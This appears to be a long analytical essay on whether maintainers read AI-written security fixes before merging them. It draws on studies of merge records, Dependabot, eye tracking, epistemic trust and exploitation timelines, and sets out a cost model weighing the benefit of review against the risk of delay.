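Some projects, including curl, now have an AI system comment on a proposed change before a person reads it. This might free the reviewer to think about harder questions, or it might lead the reviewer to focus on whatever the comments raise.

Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite research in which reviewers with AI help raised more minor issues but no additional serious ones. They suggest that the help can draw reviewers' attention towards easier problems. A reviewer who has just worked through six comments about naming and formatting may feel that the review is done.

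The number of serious issues stayed the same, so this result doesn't show that AI comments make reviewers miss flaws they would otherwise have found. The reviewers may have read as carefully as before and reported the minor issues as well. There may also have been few serious flaws left to find.

A direct test would be to plant two flaws in a change, have an AI review point out one, and compare how many people found the other with and without that review. In the eye-tracking study of mammograms, which came closer to this test, readers looked less at cancers that the AI system had missed. The same could plausibly happen with code, but the effect might be larger or smaller because a reviewer has far more places to look in a program than a radiologist has in an image.

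### When the diagnosis and the fix agree

A security report puts more pressure on a reviewer than an ordinary change does. It describes a danger, so every day of delay seems to leave users exposed. It includes a diagnosis, which saves the reviewer from looking for the cause. It may also include a fix that follows the diagnosis exactly. The reviewer can see that the two match and feel that both are right. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared the same fix with and without a diagnosis.

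Suppose an AI system reports that `save_name` can overflow because the name field holds 32 bytes and nothing limits the length. It proposes `if (len > 32) return -1;`, which would be the right fix if the diagnosis were correct, but the field holds only 16 bytes. The fix matches the report and stops the proof of concept from working. To see the error, a reviewer has to open the record's definition, and the report gives no reason to do so.

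Agreement between the diagnosis and the fix is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right, because one system wrote both. Suppose the system gets the cause wrong in one report out of five and always writes a fix that suits its diagnosis. The two then agree in every report, so when a reviewer sees that they agree, the chance that the diagnosis is right is still 80%.

Suppose the AI system and a maintainer work out the cause of a flaw separately, and each is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong cause a quarter of the time. They will both be right in 64% of cases and share a mistake in 1%, so a diagnosis they agree on is right more than 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the benefit depends on the maintainer not having seen the system's answer first, because reading the report and finding its explanation convincing isn't a second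 diagnosis.

Wrong diagnoses lead to wrong fixes, as 1Password found when it gave AI systems incorrect information about flaws. Many of the failed fixes probably suited the incorrect information quite well, so a reviewer who had only that information would have had trouble seeing what was wrong with them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people accept an answer because it fits what they expect. The eight reviewers who mistook an ordinary bug for a security flaw had just heard that the code contained one, and the bug seemed to match that description. In Papotti and colleagues' experiment, students favoured the security tool's patches even before they knew where the patches came from. They chose them 185 times out of 511, and 140 of those choices were wrong. The tool builds its patches from patterns in earlier repairs, so they may have looked more like proper security fixes than the others.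 It was also the only tool with a patch for every flaw, which alone would have raised its total.

A diagnosis also helps by showing the reviewer which lines matter and what an attacker might do with them, and Braz and colleagues showed how much a simple reminder about security can improve detection. A reviewer with a good report is probably better at judging whether the fix closes the reported hole. The report is less likely to help with a problem it doesn't mention, such as a fix that rejects people with 16-letter names.

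### Distrust of machine-made code

Programmers are often reluctant to accept code from machines. Bertram and colleagues note that many developers say they don't want automated patches in their projects, and that experts have been less willing than beginners to accept them. Kamalı and colleagues cite evidence that AI-written contributions go through more rounds of review than human ones. The extra rounds could reflect suspicion, but AI-written code may also need more correction.

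Developers at Facebook were selective about Getafix, a tool that learned from the company's own past fixes. According to Papotti and colleagues, they accepted its suggestions exactly as written in 42% of cases for one type of bug. The figure was 61% when it included lower-ranked suggestions and fixes that did the same thing in a different style. People who rewrite a suggestion or pass over the first one have evidently read it. But these were mostly small, repetitive bugs, and the developers could easily see what a good fix looked like.

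Distrust protects reviewers only if it leads them to examine the code. The students in the security patch experiment were suspicious enough to call most of the correct patches wrong or only partially correct, but a new label still led some of them to switch from a correct patch to a wrong one. A maintainer could likewise complain about AI-written code in general and still approve a particular fix because a respected company sent it with a convincing explanation.

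The older experiments may also overstate how suspicious reviewers now are of AI-written fixes. GenProg moved lines around until the tests passed, and the results often looked odd enough to make reviewers wary. A language model can write a fix in the project's own style, with sensible names and a clear comment. Such a fix is easier to review, but it lacks the oddities that used to prompt closer checking.

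## What merge records show about unread fixes

The reviewers in these experiments knew they were in a study. To learn what happens in ordinary projects, researchers mostly rely on public records. On GitHub, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, which is a page showing the changed lines, a description, any automated test results and the discussion. Anyone can later see who opened the request, who approved and merged it, how long that took and what people wrote, but not whether the person who approved the change read it.

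Merge records can be identical whether or not the maintainer read the fix. Suppose two maintainers receive the same four-line fix, and each merges it 18 minutes later without comment. One spent 15 minutes working out which values could reach the changed line, while the other was at lunch, saw a notification and merged it without reading it.

### Speed, comments and approvals

The time between opening and merging a pull request is the longest anyone can have spent reading it on its page. If a maintainer merges a 2,000-line change after 30 seconds, they didn't read it there, but they may have read it earlier in another program, especially if they asked an AI agent to write it. A long wait is even less informative, because a pull request can sit for three days and then get ten seconds of attention. Many security fixes also change so few lines that a maintainer can read those lines in a minute.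 Merge times can therefore reveal a few unread fixes, but not how many there are.

Comments are better evidence that someone read a fix. Someone who asks why a line compares a length with 32 has evidently read that line. But a careful reader who finds nothing wrong has little reason to comment. *Compatible Remediation on Vulnerabilities from Third-Party Libraries for Java Projects* (2023) examined why developers refused or accepted requests to update libraries. Developers gave a reason for all but 8 refusals (under 3% of those studied), but they usually gave none for merging.

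Asking a particular person to review a change also seems to make little difference to whether it is merged. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) covers almost 50,000 pull requests in Galaxy, a platform for analysing scientific data. Developers merged 86.8% of those with a requested reviewer and 86.3% of those without. The median time to merge was about 15 hours with a requested reviewer and 7 hours without. Reviewers may rarely have stopped a change, but people may also request them for difficult changes, and review may have improved changes that were merged anyway.

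A high merge rate doesn't show whether developers reviewed the changes they merged. In nf-core, a collection of programs for analysing biological data, developers merged 98.5% of the requests from an update bot called Renovate, according to *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026). They may have merged the requests without reading them, or read them and found nearly all of them sound.

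### Security changes by AI agents

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied how projects handled security-related pull requests from five AI coding agents. They began with 33,596 pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects and kept those that mentioned terms such as "vulnerability", "crash" or "race condition". A language model then discarded requests that were not about security, which left 675. Projects had merged 52.4% of these and closed 32.4% without merging them. The rest were still open.

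The researchers ran Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for risky patterns, on each project's code before and after the change. It gave new warnings for 104 of the 675 requests (15.4%). The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages Rabbi and colleagues report.

| AI agent | Requests | Merged | Merged requests with a warning | Rejected requests with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
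| Claude Code | 33 | 22 (67%) | 5 of 22 (23%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Copilot | 282 | 110 (39%) | 13 of 110 (12%) | 15 of 103 (15%) |
| Cursor | 54 | 27 (50%) | 3 of 27 (11%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Devin | 164 | 74 (45%) | 15 of 74 (20%) | 10 of 76 (13%) |
| Codex | 142 | 121 (85%) | 15 of 121 (12%) | 0 of 16 (0%) |
| All | 675 | 354 (52%) | 51 of 354 (14%) | 29 of 219 (13%) |

Overall, the merged requests were about as likely to have a warning as the rejected ones. If reviewers had been rejecting requests because of these weaknesses, fewer of the merged requests should have had warnings. This is the most worrying result in the study, but it doesn't show that reviewers failed to read the changes, because some scanner warnings are false alarms. For example, a maintainer may know that only the program itself can set a certain file name, and rightly ignore a warning that an outsider could misuse it.

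Projects also closed many requests without recording any judgment of the code. They gave no reason for 39% of the rejections, and another 12% were requests that had gone inactive. They cited distrust of AI-written code for under 2%.

Projects tended to reject the requests with the most warnings, including the one with the highest count, 109. Of 306 warnings about text-matching rules that an attacker could make extremely slow, 289 came from rejected Copilot requests. But at least 57 of the 87 warnings about path traversal, the kind of flaw that plexus-utils had, came from merged requests.

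The 15.4% is not a failure rate for security fixes, because Semgrep looked for new weaknesses and did not check whether a change removed the old one. In controlled tests, many AI-written fixes failed to remove the old weakness. Many of the 675 requests may also not have been fixes for a reported flaw. For instance, someone could have asked an agent to add stricter checks on user input without any AI report. All the requests date from before August 2025. Agents were weaker then, and maintainers were not yet receiving large numbers of good AI reports.

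### What predicted acceptance

Rabbi and colleagues then looked for features that predicted a merge. One was the share of a submitter's earlier requests that the project had accepted. Other things being equal, the odds of acceptance were about ten times as high for a submitter with a perfect record as for one whose earlier requests had all failed.

This may partly reflect trust in the submitter's name. People with good records may also choose better tasks for the agent and correct its work before submitting it, and some submitters may have merged their own requests. Rabbi and colleagues cite earlier research in which acceptance depended heavily on whether the same person submitted and merged the change, but they did not include this among the 24 factors they considered. If a maintainer asks an agent for a fix and merges it alone, the record shows a submitter with an excellent history and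 a quick acceptance. The maintainer may have read every line, but the fix could have been merged without anyone else reading it.

Changes with fuller explanations were less likely to belong to accepted requests. The researchers classified 2,823 commit messages, the short notes attached to each recorded change, by whether they stated both what the change did and why. Of those that stated both, 45.6% belonged to accepted requests, compared with 58.0% of the others.

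Codex wrote poor messages and got most of its requests accepted, while Devin wrote good ones and did badly, but this doesn't show that good messages put reviewers off. For the other three agents together, the acceptance rates were 48% with good messages and 50% with poor ones, so message quality seems to have made almost no difference. Reviewers may have gone straight to the code, or they may have read neither the messages nor the code.

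Projects with many open requests were less likely to merge a new one, so overloaded maintainers did not simply approve everything to clear the queue. They may still have read less of what they did merge. Requests that included test code had about half the odds of acceptance. Rabbi and colleagues think this could reflect poor AI-written tests. Reviewers may also have had more to object to, and either explanation suggests that somebody looked at the tests.

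*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), another study of agents' security requests, found that among requests projects had closed or merged, the merge rate was 68% for Python code, 57% for TypeScript and 51% for Rust. It suggests stricter review as a reason for the low Rust figure. That is possible, since Rust attracts people who care about memory errors. But the agents may also write worse Rust, which equally careful reviewers would reject more often.

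### AI credits in security advisories

Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, collected 35,774 GitHub-reviewed security advisories for publicly disclosed flaws. An advisory describes a flaw and the affected versions, and often links to the commit, or recorded change, that fixed it. The researchers searched the linked commits for signs of AI agents and found them for 469 advisories.

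For 448 of these, the commit credited an AI tool, usually by naming it as co-author in the commit message. For the other 21, the commit had only added instructions or settings for an AI tool, which doesn't show that the tool wrote the fix. The researchers had to remove 29 more advisories because a person named Devin had been mistaken for the AI agent Devin.

Of the 469 advisories, 431 appeared in the first nine months of 2026. From July to September, these advisories made up 6% to 10% of each month's total. The true share could be higher, because many people don't credit the tool, and projects can lose the credit when they combine several commits into one. It could be lower, because an advisory may link to a test or a release change as well as the fix. A credit doesn't show how much of the code the AI system wrote or whether a person rewrote it.

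The study also reports a "review lag", the time from an advisory's first publication, in either the project's own repository or the US National Vulnerability Database, to GitHub's review of the advisory. GitHub's reviewers check the advisory and match it to the affected software packages. They don't decide whether to merge the fix, so the length of the lag doesn't show whether, or how carefully, a maintainer read the code before approving it.

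The average lag was 21.95 days for the advisories with signs of AI and 19.45 days for other advisories from the same months, a difference that could be due to chance. The lag for all advisories grew by much more than this difference. For advisories that projects published themselves, excluding those with signs of AI, the median rose from 0.4 days in January 2026 to 41.4 days in September. GitHub said its reviews took longer because the number of advisories had risen sharply.

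GitHub's automatic alerts about vulnerable software rely on reviewed advisories, so this delay means some users may not hear that they need a fix until weeks after the project has released it.

### Updates from Dependabot

Most programs include libraries that other people wrote. Dependabot, a GitHub bot, checks whether a project uses a library version with a known flaw and can open a pull request to update it. The change is usually just a new version number in a list, so a developer can read every changed line without reading any of the library's new code. GitHub adds release notes and details of the library's commits, and describes the result as everything a developer needs to review and merge the fix quickly and safely.

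Developers accept most of these updates. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (2021) found that they merged 65% of security requests, often within a day. Dependabot itself closed many of the other 35%, so that figure does not measure how often developers distrusted a fix. Of the unmerged requests that the researchers examined by hand, Dependabot had replaced about half with newer ones. In *Investigating the resolution of vulnerable dependencies with dependabot security updates*, a study of JavaScript projects, developers had largely left the repair of vulnerable libraries to the bot.

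*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,823 popular projects and identified 37,313 security requests. Developers merged about three quarters of them. The median time to merge was about four hours in projects that had also set up Dependabot for routine updates, and about 18 hours in the others. The merge rate across GitHub as a whole is probably lower, because the study included only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot requests.

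In a 2017 study cited by He and colleagues, developers merged only 32% of requests from Greenkeeper, an older bot, partly because they feared that updates would break their programs. The bots and samples differ, so Dependabot's much higher rate doesn't show that developers became more trusting.

#### Automatic merging

Some projects merge Dependabot requests without a human decision. A study by He and colleagues found that automation other than Dependabot had merged about 8% of the requests it examined, including routine updates. The security fixes among them are the clearest unread fixes in any merge record, since no person approved them individually. One developer surveyed for the study wrote, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests".

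The 8% is a minimum for unread updates, because a person can also merge an update without reading it as soon as the tests pass. About 85% of the survey's respondents agreed that they respond quickly to a request they can merge safely. Most also thought that security updates took no more work to review than other updates. GitHub had refused to build automatic merging into Dependabot, saying that malicious code could then spread without a maintainer's supervision. Three projects gave the missing feature as a reason for dropping the bot.

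In 2023, attackers added malicious changes, disguised as Dependabot's work, to projects on GitHub. Reviewers who habitually trusted the bot's name would have been more likely to miss such changes.

Developers who don't read the code mostly rely on tests, but many have none. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (2024) examined 579,206 Dependabot requests and found that only 38% came with automated checks in the receiving project. A study of more active projects by He and colleagues found test results for 71% of the requests. Even good tests mainly show that the receiving program still works. They would rarely reveal whether the library's flaw is gone or whether someone has hidden new malicious code in the library.

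#### Compatibility scores

Dependabot's compatibility score is the percentage of other projects' test runs that passed after the same update. The score can be useful because other projects' tests may cover cases that one's own do not. But Dependabot can calculate it only when many projects have made exactly the same update and run tests on it, and He and colleagues found a known score on only 3.4% of requests.

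| Compatibility score | Requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 485,501 | 70% |
| Below 80% | 1,321 | 30% |
| 80% to below 90% | 1,605 | 67% |
| 90% to below 95% | 1,794 | 73% |
| 95% to below 100% | 2,228 | 84% |
| 100% | 10,303 | 80% |

Developers merged far fewer of the updates that scored badly, but they may not have been relying on the scores. An update that breaks other people's programs will often break one's own, so a developer who never noticed the score might have refused the same requests after a failed test. Some survey respondents did not know that the scores existed. Developers also merged 70% of the requests without a score, so they evidently did not require one.

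A high score might encourage automation bias if it made developers skip other checks. These merge rates can't show whether it did, because they don't show what checks developers would otherwise have made. The score also has the same limits as the tests behind it, so a malicious update that left every program working would score 100%.

#### Updates outside the records

Studies of pull requests also miss many updates. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) followed 1,677 cases in which projects adopted a security fix from Maven, a large collection of Java libraries. In 699 cases (41.7%), GitHub had no linked pull request or issue. Bots had opened 40% of a sample of the linked requests and issues, and projects adopted those updates in 9 days, compared with 89 days when a developer had opened them. Figures for Dependabot alone therefore make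 downstream projects look much faster at adopting fixes than they are.

The missing 41.7% might involve more careful reading or less, since a developer who updates a library by hand may have studied its changes first or may have run one command that updated everything.

### Measuring reading directly

Eye tracking comes closest to measuring whether someone read a change. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Only some participants saw the label on any given one of these passages.

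Participants looked at a six-line passage for about 5 seconds longer when it had the AI label, and at a more complicated 25-line passage for 15 seconds, or 60%, longer. The researchers measured thoroughness by the length of eye movements, since short movements suggest reading line by line and long ones suggest skimming. The label made no clear difference to this measure. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but they had only spent more time on it.

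This is mildly reassuring, because the AI label did not make people read less. But they were reading in front of an eye tracker, with up to ten minutes for each file and no other work waiting. The code also contained deliberate faults, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone found them, so the experiment does not show whether the reading did any good.

*How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022) reports an earlier experiment in which programmers spent about 16% less time looking at code when they worked with Copilot than when they wrote code with a human partner looking on. This result is in the opposite direction from Khojah's, perhaps because the programmers were producing code with the tool rather than reviewing someone else's finished change.

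*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes eye-tracking studies in which reviewers tended to glance over all the changed lines and then concentrate on a few parts. The first glance is not enough to count as examination. If it were counted, almost every fix that a reviewer opened would be classed as read.

A better test would have maintainers review fixes for their own projects, and would measure both reading and judgment. Some fixes would be correct and others would contain a planted mistake. With the maintainers' permission, software would record which files they opened and how long each part of the change stayed on the screen. For the invented server's `len > 32` fix, it would record whether the reviewer opened the definition of the user record, where the name field has only 16 bytes. After the reviewer decided on the fix, the researchers would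 ask what the program now does with a 20-byte name.

Approving the fix without opening the change means accepting it unread. A reviewer who opens the record's definition and still approves the fix has made a different mistake, which a reminder to read the code would not have prevented. The question about the 20-byte name would help reviewers who had the right file on the screen but didn't take it in.

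The researchers would randomly present each fix under an AI system's name or a person's to test whether AI involvement matters. They could also include the diagnosis in only some reports to test whether a matching explanation makes people check less. The planted mistakes must never reach users, so the maintainers would work on private copies of their projects, or a colleague who knew about the experiment would block the faulty fixes.

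Such a test would need more people than the eye-tracking studies had. Suppose reviewers approve 30% of faulty fixes credited to a person and 45% of those credited to an AI system. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 160 reviews of faulty fixes in each group, and somewhat more if each maintainer reviewed several.

Maintainers who know that software is recording them may also read more carefully than usual. Researchers could check for this in public merge records. If these maintainers took twice as long to merge ordinary changes after the recording began, the experiment probably underestimates how many fixes they normally accept unread.

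If GitHub keeps suitable logs, it could run a cheaper study by counting how often the person who merges a security fix never opened the page with the changed lines. The count would be rough, because some people read the code in another program and others open the page without reading it. It would still measure unread fixes more directly than the study planned in *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026), which will compare security claims with scanner results, comments, numbers of reviewers and merge decisions.

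## When it is reasonable to accept a fix unread

Most people install updates without reading the code, and they would be less safe if they waited to study it first. So even an exact count of unread fixes wouldn't show how many someone should have read.

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance. He argued that people believe far more than they could ever check, such as that smoking causes lung cancer or that relativity is correct. He considered it rational to believe a claim without having the evidence, or even being able to understand it, if you have good reason to think that someone else has the evidence and has looked into the claim properly. He thought that a patient who reads up a little and then overrules the doctor usually ends up with a worse opinion, so the rational course is sometimes not to think for oneself.

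An administrator who can't read C can reasonably install a Firefox update unread, mainly because its developers are better able to judge the code. A maintainer, by contrast, often knows the code better than whoever sent the fix. Maintainers who accept a fix unread usually lack time, not competence, so their choice is reasonable only if they have better uses for that time.

Hardwig also argued that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, because one person's trust in another is not itself evidence for the claim. If an administrator trusts a distributor, who trusts a maintainer, who trusts an AI system, whether that trust is justified depends on what the AI system did. A log showing that the repaired program withstood a day of varied attacks is evidence, whoever produced it, and is much stronger than a confident paragraph about the patch.

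### Judging an expert from outside

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thought Hardwig had made such trust sound too blind. He asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and suggested looking at their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at the opinions of other experts.

He thought an expert's track record might be the best guide, although a novice can't usually mark an expert's answers. He answered that some claims become easy to check later. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. In software, running a proof of concept can show within minutes that a flaw exists, but it may take years to find out whether a fix is right, as it did with the 2016 fix to plexus-utils. An AI tool can therefore earn a solid record for finding flaws while its record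 for fixing them is still mostly unknown. A lack of complaints doesn't show that the fixes are right, because a project with no known problems may be one that nobody has really looked at, as Robbie, a contributor to a Fedora Linux mailing list, pointed out.

A second opinion helps only if it could have gone the other way. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing, however many of them there are. For a reviewer who sees an AI-written fix, the amount that approval should add depends on this ratio:

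chance of approval if the fix is good ÷ chance of approval if the fix is bad

A reviewer who approves 95% of good fixes and 95% of bad ones is just as likely to approve a bad fix as a good one, so their approval is no evidence that the fix is good. If a reviewer instead approves every good fix and half of the bad ones, they are twice as likely to approve a good fix as a bad one. If 5% of fixes are bad before this second review, about 2.6% of the approved fixes will be bad.

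Novices can also test some of an expert's arguments. When they can't, Goldman thought they might learn something from how well each expert answers the other's objections. But he warned that a quick, smooth answer may only show good coaching, and that warning applies strongly to language models. A maintainer of the invented server would learn more by trying a 20-byte name than by asking the AI system whether it was sure about the limit of 32.

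As for interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Much of the evidence on AI-written fixes comes from companies that sell AI models or security products, so a maintainer has reason to give more weight to results from their own project.

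### A simple model

A maintainer who has some idea of how often a tool's fixes are bad still has to decide whether to delay the next one for review. That depends on how much harm a bad fix would do and what might happen while the fix waits. The values below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Chance that the fix does harm | 0.05 |
| d | Chance that review catches a harmful fix | 0.5 |
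| H | Loss if a harmful fix goes in | 2,000,000 |
| p | Chance that the reported flaw is real | 0.9 |
| r | Chance that attackers exploit a real flaw during the delay | 0.01 |
| V | Loss if they do | 2,000,000 |
| c | Cost of the review | 500 |

Accepting the fix unread has an expected loss of h × H. Reviewing it first costs c, adds an expected loss of p × r × V from attacks during the delay, and still leaves (1 − d) × h × H from harmful fixes that the reviewer misses. Review before acceptance therefore pays when:

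d × h × H > c + p × r × V

| Case | Review saves | Review and delay cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review, attack unlikely (d = 0.5, r = 0.01) | 50,000 | 18,500 | Review first |
| Careful review, attack likely (d = 0.5, r = 0.2) | 50,000 | 360,500 | Install first, review afterwards |
| Cursory review, attack unlikely (d = 0.05, r = 0.01) | 5,000 | 18,500 | Don't wait for this review |

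Nearly all of the downside of review here comes from leaving the flaw open, not from the reviewer's time. The careful review is worth the wait only if the chance of an attack during the delay is at most 2.75%. If that chance is 1%, a review must catch at least 18.5% of harmful fixes to be worth the wait. The cursory review catches too few, but a better one would catch enough, so the third case is not a reason to give up on review.

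When an attack is likely, somebody should still read the fix after it goes in. If a reviewer reads it the next day, and nine tenths of any harm would have come after that, the review saves 45,000 and costs 500, with no extra exposure to attack. This works less well when removing the fix doesn't undo the damage, as with Debian's weak keys, though a review in the first week would have left far fewer keys to replace.

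The model's most important omission is probably the fix that does no harm but doesn't work. If 40% of fixes leave the hole open, installing them at once prevents only 60% of the attacks that the formula attributes to delay. In the first case, the cost of delay falls from 18,000 to 10,800. The formula also omits the value of catching a useless fix, since people who think they are protected stop looking for a better one. Both corrections favour review, but not enough to justify it in the second case, where delay would still cost 216,000.

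Other omitted factors favour speed. Reviewers sometimes reject good fixes, which prolongs the exposure. Reviewing one fix also takes time away from others, so c can be much higher than the reviewer's pay.

The model also treats h as fixed, although a malicious contributor would look for a project where nobody reads the fixes. A project that never reviews any fixes cannot tell when h has risen, so reading some is worthwhile partly because it shows whether the others are safe to leave unread.

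### How soon attackers strike

The chance of an attack during the delay decides the first two cases, but the best-known figures don't measure it. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the average time to exploitation was −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, seven days before a patch was available. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. But this average can include only flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't measure how many others they left alone.

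*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, which sells data on exploited flaws, found the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. That is 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the public catalogue over the same period, which implies that about 35,000 were published. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks the 495 down by when the attacks began.

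| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

The 75 flaws in the second row are about 0.2% of those published. If r is 0.002 for a month's delay, review and delay together cost about 4,100 in the example, and even the cursory review is just about worth its cost. More than 60% of the flaws came under attack over a month after publication, long after a short review would have finished. Many of those attacks presumably hit victims who had not installed a fix at all.

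This estimate of r is rough and probably too low, because some attacks go undetected and, as Garrity notes, evidence often surfaces late. The publication date is also an imperfect starting point. He explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that some flaws had appeared in public advisories before they entered the catalogue.

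Individual flaws also differ widely from the average. A third of the 495 flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, which attackers can reach from anywhere. VentureBeat's *Claude Mythos exposed a hard truth* describes two cases from 2026 in which waiting a month would have been reckless. Attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in Marimo, a programming notebook, after 9 hours and 41 minutes.

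AI-found flaws don't seem to attract more attacks than others. Garrity counted 1,061 of them and found evidence of exploitation for 14, or 1.3%. Only one of the 126 catalogued flaws from Project Glasswing was among the 14. However, many of the AI-found flaws were recent, so attackers had had little time to exploit them.

#### From a published fix to an attack

A fix shows attackers where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes the "patch gap", the period in which a fix is public but many machines don't have it yet. Claude Mythos Preview was given 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and produced working attacks for eight. According to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*, the first attack was ready within an hour of the patch becoming available,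 18 days before the Firefox release with that fix. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* reports that all eight took about twelve hours. Without access to Windows source code, the model also located 18 of 21 flaws in the Windows kernel in under six hours.

The experiment measured what an attacker with a strong AI model could do, not how often attackers do it. VulnCheck's data show only a modest change so far. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200.

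Even discussing a fix in public may now be risky. Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language, shared a patch for discussion, and within about ten minutes his website was receiving requests that tried to exploit that kind of flaw (Willison, 2026). Websites get such probes all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. But in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes him as saying that his own AI agents could work out the attack from a rough idea of the problem.

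Much of the delay before a fix comes out has nothing to do with reading it. Researchers at the security company Wiz reported two serious flaws to the developers of PHP on 24 August 2026. According to a timeline that Willison reproduces, the PHP team acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released fixes on 21 October. Willison wrote that attacks were already circulating the night before the release because details had leaked. The acknowledgement alone took four weeks, so an hour spent reading the final patch would have made little difference. In the model, c covers the hour a reviewer spends on a fix, and r covers the whole time the fix waits for that hour.

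### Careful upstream, quick downstream

A maintainer can be right to hold a fix for review even if an administrator would be right to install the same fix immediately. While the maintainer reviews the fix in private, attackers can exploit the flaw only if they found it themselves or learned of it through a leak, so r is fairly low. The maintainer knows the code, which raises d. One review also protects every user, so the possible losses on both sides of the formula far exceed the cost of the reviewer's time.

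After the release, attackers can use the fix to find the flaw, so r rises. The administrator has probably never seen the code, so d is low. If the maintainer caught half of the harmful fixes, h has fallen from 5% to about 2.6%. Suppose d and r are both 0.05 and the flaw is certainly real. Another review would then save about 2,600 and cost 100,500.

Review delays also add up across projects. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes applications built from many open-source components, each of which needs its own patch and release in sequence. If five projects in such a chain each hold the fix for three days for review, users at the end of the chain wait 15 days.

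In a June directive, CISA (2026) told US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest. CyberScoop reported that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the directive's criteria. Garrity lists the criteria as evidence of exploitation, ease of automating the attack, technical impact and public exposure. All four concern r and V, and none concerns the chance that the update itself does harm. Leaving out that risk makes sense only if somebody upstream has already dealt with it.

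#### When each side trusts the other

Suppose the maintainer merged the fix unread, so that h is still 5% when the fix reaches the administrator. A downstream review would save 5,000, far less than 100,500. Installing at once remains the administrator's best choice, although nobody has examined the fix. Downstream users can't make up for a missing upstream review by acting sensibly on their own behalf, and they usually can't tell that it is missing.

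The maintainer may also have had reasons for trust. Perhaps a security company's researchers had confirmed the flaw and expected the maintainer to judge the patch, while the Linux distributors tested only that the program still ran. In that case, Hardwig's condition fails even though everyone trusted someone competent.

#### One mistake in many projects

The division of labour also depends on upstream projects making different mistakes. Suppose a thousand projects each accept an AI-written fix for the same type of flaw, and each fix has a 5% chance of doing harm. If the mistakes are independent, about 50 fixes will be bad, probably in different ways. But if one AI model wrote all of them and has a 5% chance of mishandling that type of flaw, there is a 5% chance that all thousand are bad in the same way, and otherwise all of them are good.

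The average is 50 bad fixes either way, so the formula gives the same answer for each project. But with the shared mistake, an attacker could use much the same method against a thousand projects, which would all need repairs at once. No one would have foreseen the mistake from a perfect record on other types of flaw. People have spread mistakes widely too, as when Debian's change to OpenSSL reached Ubuntu, but that was one project's package, and its users knew where it came from.

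A second AI model could review the first one's fixes, which helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Greptile, which sells AI code review, found that GPT models were better at catching the typical faults in Claude's code and Claude was better at catching those in Codex's, according to a summary in the newsletter tl;dr sec. But in 1Password's study, rival companies' models often made the same weak repair to Spring AI, so a second model may well repeat the first one's mistake.

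### What the two sides dispute

People who want faster, more automatic fixing mainly argue that r is high and rising. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's conclusion that projects need to write and release fixes faster because secrecy no longer gives them much time. After Claude wrote attacks on Firefox, Anthropic also called for defenders to speed up, though it noted that the browser's other defences would have stopped those attacks.

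Their second argument concerns c. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and over 40 in one month of 2026. In comments quoted by Willison, he says about three quarters contained something that needed attention. The time he spends reading one fix closely delays his work on another real flaw. He already uses AI tools to sort the reports and draft fixes for review. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Jamie Thomas of IBM wants to go further and have AI tools assess whether patches cause new problems. If an exhausted volunteer would catch only one harmful fix in twenty, an automatic check might well catch more and so have the higher d.

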